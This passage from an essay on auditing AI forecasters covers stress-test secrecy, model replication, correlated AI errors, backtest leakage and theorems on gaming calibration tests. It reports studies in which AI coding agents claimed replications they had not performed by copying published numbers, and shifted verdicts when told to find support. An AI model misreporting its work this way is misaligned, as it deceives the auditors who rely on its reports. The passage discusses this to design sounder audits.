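Barr also expects public comments to push capital requirements down. Banks will report errors that exaggerate their losses but have every reason to keep quiet about errors in their favour. Independent economists with no stake could report both kinds, but they can only read the equations. They cannot rerun the full test because the detailed data on banks' loans are confidential, whereas banks can at least run the models on their own loans. Few people may comment at all. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts five comments.

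How much banks will exploit the models is still unknown. Barr points out that the proposal acknowledged the problem without estimating its size. Hintze reports the counter-argument that bank examiners can watch for sudden shifts in lending. Barr's figure of $115 billion is not an estimate of exploitation but the additional capital that banks would have appeared to retain in the 2024 or 2025 test if the Fed had used its new models for credit, market and operational risk. The Fed expected changes to its income model to largely offset this, but Barr doubted they would.

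Barr also worries that public review will make the models slow to change. In February 2026 the Fed kept existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider comments before calculating new ones. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had warned about. A single delay while the Fed introduces a new procedure is weak evidence that later reviews will be slow too. His point that nobody can take back a published model is harder to answer.

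The same trade-off would arise with an AI forecaster. A critic who can run a frozen model thousands of times can discover which document led to a wrong forecast, but a company whose subsidy depends on the forecast could use the same access to reword its application until it got the result it wanted. Giving confidential access to independent examiners would reduce this risk, although they would have to show any error they found to a court or a parliamentary committee rather than to the public.

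Keeping a model secret helps only when the people being forecast could exploit it. Publishing actuaries' assumptions about death rates does not make anyone live longer, so the argument for keeping stress tests closed does not apply to pension forecasts.

### The British Treasury's model

In Britain, the Industry Act 1975 required the Treasury to let members of the public run the main official economic model on their own assumptions for a reasonable fee. The Treasury also had to publish forecasts at least twice a year and, from time to time, an analysis of the errors that would have remained even if its assumptions had been correct.

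The Treasury's economic model alone was not enough to reproduce the government's forecasts. The ITEM Club, a group of private economists founded in 1977, used the model for decades to produce forecasts that differed from the government's. Economists who run such a model have to make assumptions about future oil prices, world trade and government policy. They also adjust individual equations by hand when they think the equations have gone off course or miss something important.

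In 1983 Britain's social science research council set up a bureau at the University of Warwick, directed by the econometrician Kenneth Wallis, to compare the main British economic models. Its staff obtained working copies of the models from the Treasury and several other teams, then made the same change in each, such as a rise in public spending. The results differed widely. Extra spending raised output for some years in most of the large models, but had much less effect in one from Liverpool, which assumed that people anticipate the consequences of policy and that markets adjust quickly. The staff traced much of the disagreement to a few parts of the models, notably the exchange rate equations.

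They also analysed old forecasts from teams that supplied the necessary details. They reran each forecast with the actual values of oil prices, world trade and policy, and again without the forecasters' manual adjustments. The figures below are an invented example for a year in which the economy grew by 1%.

| Version of the forecast | Growth | Error |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
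| With the true oil price, world trade and policy | 2.2% | 1.2 points |
| The same, without manual adjustments | 2.6% | 1.6 points |

Wrong assumptions account for 0.8 points of the published error. The equations alone would have been off by 1.6 points, and the forecasters' adjustments reduced that error by 0.4 points. In the real comparisons, the adjustments generally made forecasts more accurate, and no team was consistently the best.

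Kashin and colleagues could not do this for the pension forecasts, because they had the published numbers but no model to rerun. They found a material bias without being able to reconstruct any of the forecasts, which counts against premise 3 if "replication" covers every way of finding a fault. The Warwick staff went further and located the sources of error. They needed working models and the forecasters' adjustments to do this, but they did not need to be able to make those adjustments themselves. Once the outcome is known, an auditor could do something similar with an AI forecaster by correcting the false documents it had used and rerunning the frozen model to see how much of the error disappears. The remaining error would come from the system's judgment or from chance, and the auditor could not tell which from the rerun.

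## Whether other AI systems can serve as the outside team

Premise 4, that nobody could reconstruct the work of a superhuman forecaster, holds for people but might not hold for other AI systems. Three companies' systems matched the superforecasters at about the same time, so a company that builds a superhuman forecaster probably won't have the only one for long. Auditors could then use a rival system to produce a separate forecast from the same evidence. This would help only if the rival didn't make the same mistakes and people had some way to judge its output.

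### Rerunning and rebuilding published results

In 2024, AI systems were poor at replication. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the Institute for Replication randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Human-only teams couldn't use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT without looking at the paper, code or data.

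| Type of team | Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a paper's claims) as human-only teams. ChatGPT therefore seems to have made people worse at finding the errors that matter most in an audit.

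The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. Newer agents can open files, install missing software, run programs and fix them when they crash. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. For nearly all the tasks, the correct answer is a published result that the original data and code are known to produce. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. The best agent in 2024 scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an older test of the same skill.

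*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) applies this ability to 384 papers from three political science journals. In its workflow, a language model downloads the files, interprets error messages and decides what to try next, but fixed program code does all the calculations, so the same version always gives the same numbers. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the 251 papers with accessible materials.

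These are all reruns, which people can do too. With a superhuman forecaster, people would lose the ability to do reconstructions. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested reconstruction on 48 economics and political science papers that human replicators had already reproduced. They gave agents the data, a description of the methods and empty tables to fill in, and hid the paper, its code and its results. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.4, matched the sign of the original coefficient 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. Both figures exclude the fifth of coefficients it failed to produce.

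An automated diagnosis attributed more of the discrepancies to the papers than to the agents. One paper, for example, didn't specify which code in the data stood for Democrats. One agent guessed 100, and another correctly guessed 200. Results also varied when an agent repeated the work. Whole tables usually received similar grades, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between two runs.

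### Finding errors that nobody has pointed out

An agent can match every published number without noticing that the analysis is wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested error-finding directly by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything. In controlled trials summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of planted errors, though the errors and papers were different.

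AI and human reviewers also tend to notice different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that their findings overlapped little and that the AI agents caught bugs human reviewers hadn't raised, which silently corrupted calculations.

Deep errors of reasoning have been harder for AI to find. In 1985 the economist Jean Tirole published a proposition about asset bubbles that was false as stated, and no correction was published until May 2026. That month Toda, who co-wrote the correction, asked several AI systems to check the proof, and he described the results in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026). None found the real flaw unaided. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro called the core logic correct, but when Toda questioned a particular step, it agreed that the step was unjustified. After several more prompts, it constructed a valid counterexample that differed from the published one.

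ChatGPT Pro needed only one prompt to find an error in a 1992 paper, but a correction had been public since 2023 and may have been in the model's training data. Toda tested only four papers, all chosen because he knew their flaws. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since his tests, so the failure on Tirole's proof may be weak evidence about current ones.

### When the replicator can see the answer

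An agent can also report a successful replication that it hasn't carried out. Ten of the tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench are impossible because data or code is missing, and the correct response is to say so. Claude Code and Codex both did so every time when they couldn't see the original paper. When Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues supplied the paper, Claude Code did so 63% of the time and Codex 90%. The agents had taken the expected numbers from the text.

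The team then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex fell further, to 60%, while Claude Code scored 70%, no worse than when it had the paper without this instruction. Each figure rests on only 30 attempts, but seeing the published results seems to have lowered Claude Code's score, and the instruction to match them doesn't seem to have lowered it further.

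In another experiment, the instructions biased an agent's conclusions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When told to look for supporting results, Claude Code produced almost the same estimates, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Auditors should therefore hide the original forecast from the replicator and compare the two sets of numbers instead of relying on the replicator's verdict.

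### What 150 agents disagreed about

Even agents that work alone and without pressure can reach different results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 copies of Claude Code the same ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the US stock market. Each agent tested the same six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed. The middle half of their estimates of the annual change in volume spanned 10.7 percentage points.

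Almost all of that spread came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Agents that used dollars found that volume grew about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell nearly 5%. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 points. Both answers can be right, because the price of a share rose over the decade. The disagreement revealed an ambiguity in the question that a single agent's answer would have hidden. Forecasters might similarly disagree about whether a pension fund will run out of money if only some of them count a government bailout as running out.

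Agreement among the agents was harder to interpret. All 150 estimated a trend by ordinary regression, whereas 58% of the human teams in a similar study had worked with relative changes. The instructions may have encouraged regression, but a reader who saw only the agents' work wouldn't have known that there was another option. The agents' choices also depended on the underlying model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6, the smaller model, chose one statistic. Every agent running Opus 4.6 chose another, so fifty runs of Opus were no more informative about that choice than a single run.

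Gao and Xiao then let the agents revise their work. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of their estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports made many estimates converge, but largely through imitation. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Replicators that can see one another's work may therefore agree without having resolved their original differences.

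Variation is more useful when someone organises it. In a system that Gao and Xiao built afterwards, one agent lists alternative analyses of a published paper, another rules out the indefensible ones before seeing any results, and others run the rest and review the code. The median cost was $56 per paper, for reanalysis on a scale that used to take years of researchers' time. In two of the ten papers they tested, none of the alternatives gave a statistically significant result in the published direction.

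### The value of a correlated second opinion

Suppose a forecaster and a replicator each make a material error in 100 of 1,000 forecasts, and that whenever both are wrong they have made the same mistake, so their forecasts agree. The value of their agreement as evidence depends on how often both are wrong on the same forecast.

| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
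| Both right | 810 | 846 |
| Only one right | 180 | 108 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 46 |
| Chance of an error when they agree | 1.2% | 5.2% |

Without a replicator, the chance that the forecast is wrong is 10%. If an independent replicator agrees with the forecast, that chance falls to 1.2% (10 ÷ 820), but if the correlated replicator agrees, it falls only to 5.2% (46 ÷ 892). The correlated replicator repeats nearly half of the forecaster's errors, and comparing the two forecasts would not reveal those errors.

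A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for some tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By the formula applied to the regions in the climate study, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise this above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those.

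The assumption that two wrong systems make the same mistake is also plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

The best-known figure for forecasts is even higher, but it is misleading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so surprising events count as shared errors even for forecasters who reasoned well. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1. The models also had no access to news. An auditor would need to know how often two systems depart from the evidence in the same way,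 and 0.77 probably overstates that.

Better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Forecasting models can have correlated errors no matter who builds them. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining models improved forecasts of US COVID-19 cases by 34%, but would have improved them by 97% if the models' errors had been independent and unbiased.

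AI systems sometimes make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence, and auditors can reduce this overlap. If two systems read the same news article with a false inflation figure, both may repeat the error even if they were built very differently. A replicating system that ran its own searches and took figures from primary sources would be more likely to expose the error.

### Who checks the replicator

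Suppose a government's AI system estimates a 4% chance that the state pension fund will run out of money in 2060, and an equally capable system trying to replicate the forecast estimates 20%. Officials who can't check the first forecast can't check the second either. They could consult a third system, but they would have no better grounds for trusting that one or any system after it.

Checking a reported error often takes far less skill than finding it, but this regress assumes that the two take equal skill. A proof in the 1992 paper that Toda tested wrongly assumed that if a sequence of numbers never settles down, it must keep making jumps larger than some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample, since it swings between −1 and 1 forever in ever smaller steps. The correction took 31 years to appear, but a mathematics student could check the counterexample in minutes. For forecasts,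 how much easier it is to check an error than to find it depends on the kind of error.

| Reported error | How a person could confirm it |
|---|---|
| A false figure | Look it up in the primary source |
| A program that doesn't do what its makers intended | Run it on a small example with a known answer |
| An invalid step in an argument | Check a counterexample |
| Missing evidence | Add the evidence and rerun the forecaster |
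| Too much weight on one piece of evidence | No direct test |
| A wrong assumption about something nobody recorded | No direct test |

*Can AI do replications?* describes a program error in an economics paper whose code calculated leads and lags by counting rows of data. If a year is missing, the previous row isn't from the previous year, and anyone who looks at the rows can see that. Missing evidence is a mixed case, because a rerun shows how far the forecast moves once the evidence is added, but not how far it should have moved.

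Confirming answers also gets more out of a group of AI systems than voting does. For 98% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so someone who could always recognise it would score 98%. The majority vote scored only 84%.

False alarms make this harder. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes cases in which authors confirmed and fixed problems that AI agents had reported, but warns that a faulty audit can lead people to reject correct results. A person may also need to know a lot about a subject to recognize a bad argument. Google's Gemini produced plausible but mistaken defenses of Tirole's proof over several rounds, and Toda recognized the mistakes because he already knew the answer. One proposal for helping less expert people decide is to have AI critics argue before a judge.

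A replicator that reports no errors may have missed them all. Auditors can estimate how many it misses by planting errors, as Litvak did. They could put false figures into some of the forecaster's saved documents and count how many the replicator catches, which requires no skill at forecasting. But a good score would show only that the replicator catches the kinds of error that people know how to plant. Auditors could also compare two AI systems' lists of errors to estimate how many remain, but the estimate would be too low because the systems tend to overlook the same errors.

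In the pension case, how officials can choose between the two forecasts depends on why they differ. If the forecaster produced its 4% forecast from an outdated table of death rates, the replicator can identify the table and any official can check it. If both systems used the same correct data but weighed it differently, neither can show that the other made a mistake. Officials would then have to choose largely by how accurate each system had been in the past.

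## What a prediction track record can prove

Officials who can't check either of two conflicting forecasts can still compare the forecasters' past results. Trusting a forecaster because of its record means inferring that its past scores reflect skill rather than luck or leaked answers, and that the skill extends to the question at hand. AI track records are also harder to use in practice because a company may replace its model every few months, and the record covers only the old model's forecasts.

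### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions. For each question, an auditor subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's. The average difference is the gap between their Brier scores, and the variance of the differences shows how much luck can move that average. To detect a true gap, the auditor needs approximately this many independent questions:

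n = 7.84 × variance ÷ gap²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good forecasters to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 for the differences, which gives a variance of 0.0225.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
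| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 |

Superforecasters beat Polymarket by 0.015 over the 16 Senate races that Good Judgment scored. If the standard deviation stayed the same, an auditor would need about 780 races to detect a lead of that size.

The standard deviation of the per-question difference in Brier scores is smaller when two forecasters usually give similar probabilities. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares superforecasters with market prices on the 57 resolved market questions from ForecastBench's 2024 round. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The confidence interval for the gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.065. Even with a standard deviation that small, 57 questions would reliably reveal only gaps of 0.024 or more, and the observed gap was 0.017.

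The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose they come in groups of 20, such as 20 questions about the same election, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Each question then provides about a third as much information as an independent one (1 ÷ 2.9), and detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 5,100 questions.

An auditor needs an especially long track record to settle a dispute about rare disasters. Suppose each of many banks has a 1% chance of failing, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. An insurance premium based on the 3% forecast would be three times what it should be. But the expected Brier scores differ by only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004. The variance of the difference is about 0.000016, so the auditor needs about 780 banks to tell the forecasters apart. About eight of those banks would be expected to fail, and the forecasters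 would tie if about 16 did, so the sample has to be large enough that the number of failures is rarely double the expected number by chance.

Small samples can also make unequal forecasters look equal. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, criticised the 2024 paper *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, which compared a group of language models with a human crowd on 31 questions. The paper treated the two as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by that standard it was also equivalent to someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25. FutureSearch admits that much of its work would be obsolete if superhuman forecasting were easy, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

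Live questions accumulate slowly. Metaculus used 99 for its spring 2026 comparison. At that rate, it would take about 18 seasons to reach 1,764, and few AI models stay in use that long.

### Answers that leak into backtests

A backtest can produce a long record in a day, because the outcomes are already known. The backtest is valid only if the forecaster can't find out what happened.

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested it on 177 Metaculus questions that had resolved after October 2023, which they gave as the end of the model's training data, and restricted its searches to articles published before a certain date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The researchers called the bot superhuman because they considered such crowds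 mostly superhuman.

FutureSearch reports that the result did not hold up when Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, tried the system on other questions. His test was informal, and a failed replication doesn't by itself show what went wrong. Critics suspected that some answers had leaked through the search results, and that the model's training data ran later than the team assumed.

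The claim would have been weak even without leakage. The bot's technical report gives Brier scores of 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd. With a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting such a small gap would take about 54,000 questions. The bot reached 0.0934 only after Platt scaling, which the team did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Without the scaling, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

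Unequal treatment has also distorted comparisons between human forecasters. Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters* traces a claim that the best amateur forecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by 30% to an unpublished study. That study found a 35% difference, but it combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' lead was 10% and not statistically significant.

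Search engines' date filters do not reliably exclude later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. Leakage was widespread and substantially inflated forecasting scores. One cause is that a website can update an old page after the event while the search engine keeps the old date.

An article can reveal an answer even if it hasn't been edited since publication. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that returned an article about how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of what happened on January 6, 2021, so its appearance in the results was a clue. A better forecaster would presumably make more use of such clues, in which case leaky backtests most overstate the skill of the strongest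 systems.

Stricter filters reduce the problem. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a benchmark that screens search results for later information. In a sample of 10,000 results that passed the screen, a language model found 137, or 1.37%, that stated a fact from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others, though the full sample could contain about 30 more. A forecaster may read many results, and if leaks are independent, reading 20 gives it about a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak.

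A model may also remember outcomes from its training. Testers can compare its accuracy on events before and after the end of its training data, but lower accuracy on the later events isn't always a sign of leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that a model's legitimate knowledge depends on how far an event is from the end of its training data. Testers therefore have to separate the effects of remembered answers and fresher background knowledge. It is simpler for an auditor to count only forecasts that an independent party recorded before the outcome.

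### Choosing questions and winners

Testers can also leak answers through their choice of questions. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that people asked in 2024 and keeps only those with known answers. "Will this president leave office before 2030?" has a known answer in 2026 only if the president has already left, so the right answer is always yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions whose answers the tester could have verified by now, whatever the outcome. The bias is harder to see when a program writes the questions from later news. If a company shut down in 2024, newspapers would write little about it in 2025, so the program would produce few questions about a year in which the company did badly.

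Easy questions make a record look good even without leakage. A forecaster who gives 3% to events with a 3% chance gets a Brier score of about 0.03, even if it took little skill to see that the events were unlikely. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, according to Dominus. A score therefore means little unless the auditor knows what a simple method would have scored on the same questions.

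Companies can also enter many versions of a system and advertise the best one. Suppose 100 equally good versions answer 200 questions, and the difference between each version's squared error and a benchmark's has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. If the versions' luck is independent, the best one will appear about 0.027 better than the average one. That is more than the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench.

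Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against market prices. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) were the only entries significantly more accurate than the market. Chance alone could have produced about two such results. But others had singled out both entries before the analysis, so the uncorrected p-values are better evidence than they would be if Dominus had picked the two entries for their results.

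The scores compare each entry with the market price ten days after the one the forecasters were shown. The market had more information by then, so an entry that copied the price it was shown would be expected to lose slightly to the benchmark. Dominus instead describes the benchmark as the price the forecasters were shown, which makes most entries look slightly worse than they were.

An auditor can prevent this kind of selection by requiring a company to name one version in advance, or by testing the winner again on new questions. Metaculus uses the second method when it chooses its ten best bots based on questions that the Pros don't answer.

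### Comparing records on different questions

Auditors sometimes have to compare forecasters who never answered the same questions, as ForecastBench does with current AI systems and the superforecasters of 2024. On market questions, it adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose an AI system's squared error is 0.060 on questions where the market's is 0.077, and the superforecasters' is 0.083 on questions where the market's is 0.100. Both beat the market by 0.017, so they are equal after the adjustment, although the AI system's raw error is much lower.

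The Forecasting Research Institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Ranking them by adjusted score gave a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 when ranking them by ordinary Brier score.

The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on the kind of question. But Dominus found that forecasters generally did better relative to the market when its price was near 50%. Across all entries, this effect was twice as large as the superforecasters' lead. It was smaller among the best forecasters, though, and the superforecasters' mix of questions happened to cancel most of it, so correcting for the mix changed their score by only 0.0006. The adjustment seems to have worked here, but it might not with another set of questions.

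Adjusting for difficulty can't correct for how the human forecasters worked. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and updated little, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it is right that an AI system matching people who work alone hasn't necessarily matched the best human team.

### Copying the market price

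ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a forecaster can score well on market questions by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

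A high correlation doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasters who work separately will also tend to agree. Dominus's calculations show more directly how much seeing the market price helps. In August 2026, submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price, which is worse than copying it exactly, and 51.5 when they didn't, which is little better than always saying 50%.

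Copying market prices can't fully explain the top scores, since the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Both scores therefore measure how well a forecaster can do with access to market prices.

The Forecasting Research Institute had disclosed much of this itself. It published the 0.994 figure and reported that the best models all had access to the crowd's forecast. It also keeps a separate leaderboard for systems that don't get prices. It told Dominus that the latest market price is the right benchmark for systems with search tools. Its scoring is meant to rank a forecaster above the market only if it outperforms the market.

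An auditor needs to know whether a system copies market prices, because most policy questions have no market. A system that depends on prices could have an excellent record and still be poor at forecasting a pension fund's finances. An auditor with access to a frozen model can test for copying by removing the market price from its inputs, blocking searches for other prices, and scoring the new forecasts.

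### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even an honest record on fair questions may not prove knowledge if the forecaster can plan for the test. Economists and statisticians have found that an auditor generally cannot design a test that informed forecasters pass and ignorant ones fail if there is only one forecaster and the auditor has no prior knowledge of how the events come about.

Calibration alone doesn't show how useful a forecaster is. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. A forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one isn't calibrated, because it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. But those forecasts are far more useful than always saying 50%.

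Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated whatever the weather does. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short version of the proof, which treats forecasting as a game against Nature:

1. Nature chooses a sequence of wet and dry days. The forecaster chooses a rule that turns past weather into forecasts, rounded to the nearest 10%, say. Both may choose at random, and the forecaster tries to keep its calibration error low.
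2. Suppose the forecaster knew the probabilities that Nature was using, but not the resulting weather. It could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce that. Over many days it would be nearly calibrated.
3. The minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. If the forecaster can keep its expected loss low whenever it knows Nature's random strategy, it must also have one random strategy that keeps the loss equally low against every strategy.
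4. The forecaster can therefore be nearly calibrated without knowing Nature's strategy.

The forecaster has to randomise. If an adversary who controlled the weather could predict each forecast, they could make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and keep it sunny otherwise.

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the argument to every test that ends after a fixed number of days and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could usually pass by reporting the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know it has a randomized strategy that passes just as often.

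*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example that doesn't need the theorem. An auditor passes a forecaster that gave the observed weather a higher probability than a benchmark did. Ten days can produce 1,024 sequences of wet and dry weather. The forecaster picks one at random, gives it a probability of zero, and raises the probability of every other sequence slightly above the benchmark's. It fails only if the sequence it ruled out occurs, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The auditor could demand a clear margin over the benchmark, but would then fail a true expert whenever the benchmark was right.

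Prior knowledge about the process can help a test expose an ignorant forecaster. Suppose everyone agrees that machines in a factory break down independently, with the same unknown probability. An ignorant forecaster has to name one probability instead of hedging between several, so enough breakdowns will expose a wrong answer. Pomatto works out when such restrictions are strong enough for a test to work. Auditors have no comparably firm rules about recessions or elections.

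*Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extends the impossibility result to a broad class of tests that use only the forecasts made along the way. Better tests exist, but they also require the forecasts the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one in which the forecaster must submit a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history.

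Few human experts could supply such a theory, but a frozen AI model comes close because an auditor can give it invented histories and record its answers. However, Foster and Vohra warn that a test of this general kind may take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster.

Brier scores are still useful despite the theorems. A Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a second term, which is lower when the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.25, while an expert who knows the pattern scores 0. An auditor who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell whether 0.25 is a bad score, but can see that the expert did better.

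A government should therefore never buy forecasts based on calibration alone. It might pay a company for passing a calibration test and fine it heavily for failing, hoping to deter companies that know nothing. But such a company could accept the contract and expect to pass by using Foster and Vohra's method.

### Setting rivals against each other

Comparing forecasters avoids the impossibility results if one of them is informed. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. One check, for example, would cover all the months in which one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one forecaster will fail if they keep disagreeing. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass, and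 an ignorant rival will fail except under a set of possible processes that is small in a technical sense.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that a simple comparison can identify, within a fixed time, which of two experts is informed. The minimax argument fails when one rival is informed. A forecaster tested alone who doesn't know whether the climate is wet or dry can report a mixture of the two, and the auditor has nothing to compare it with. A rival who knows which climate it is will soon do better than the mixture. If the rivals' forecasts are almost identical, no comparison can separate them, but the auditor then has little reason to choose between them.

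An auditor comparing two forecasters learns only from the questions on which they disagree. If one forecaster gives a probability of 30%, the other gives 40%, and 40% is right, the auditor needs about 750 such questions to tell which is better, according to the sample-size formula. If the first gives 60% instead, the auditor needs about 190. Auditors can therefore save time by running rival systems on a large pool of questions and following up the ones on which their forecasts differ most.

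Comparative tests are less reliable when no forecaster knows the true probabilities. As Foster and Vohra report, Olszewski and Sandroni showed that several ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test meant to find one who knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter test that ignorant forecasters can't pass together, except in a small set of cases, but some true experts also fail it. Real AI systems don't know the true probabilities, so an auditor can learn from a comparison which system is better, but not whether the better one is good enough. A comparison also can't reveal an error that both systems make.

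### Making ignorance expensive

The minimax theorem proves that an ignorant forecaster has a winning strategy, but not that anyone could compute it. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is believed to be extremely hard. The test treats the sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by a list of its possible prime factors. A forecaster fails if the factors are correct and it had considered them very unlikely given the number. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, but an ignorant one would have to be ready for any number, so it would need to find the factors itself.

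They also describe a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by acting as the powerful prover in an interactive proof. More generally, they show that for any limit on computing time, there are somewhat more complex tests that no ignorant forecaster within that limit can pass.

This suggests that an auditor should compare the forecaster's computing power with the test's, but it doesn't provide a ready-made test, because inflation figures and election results don't reveal the factors of large numbers. Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A superhuman AI system judged by a calibration chart would be a clear example. An auditor should give it harder tests and keep some details secret. Secrecy alone doesn't get around the theorem, because the forecaster can prepare for a mixture of possible tests.

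### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

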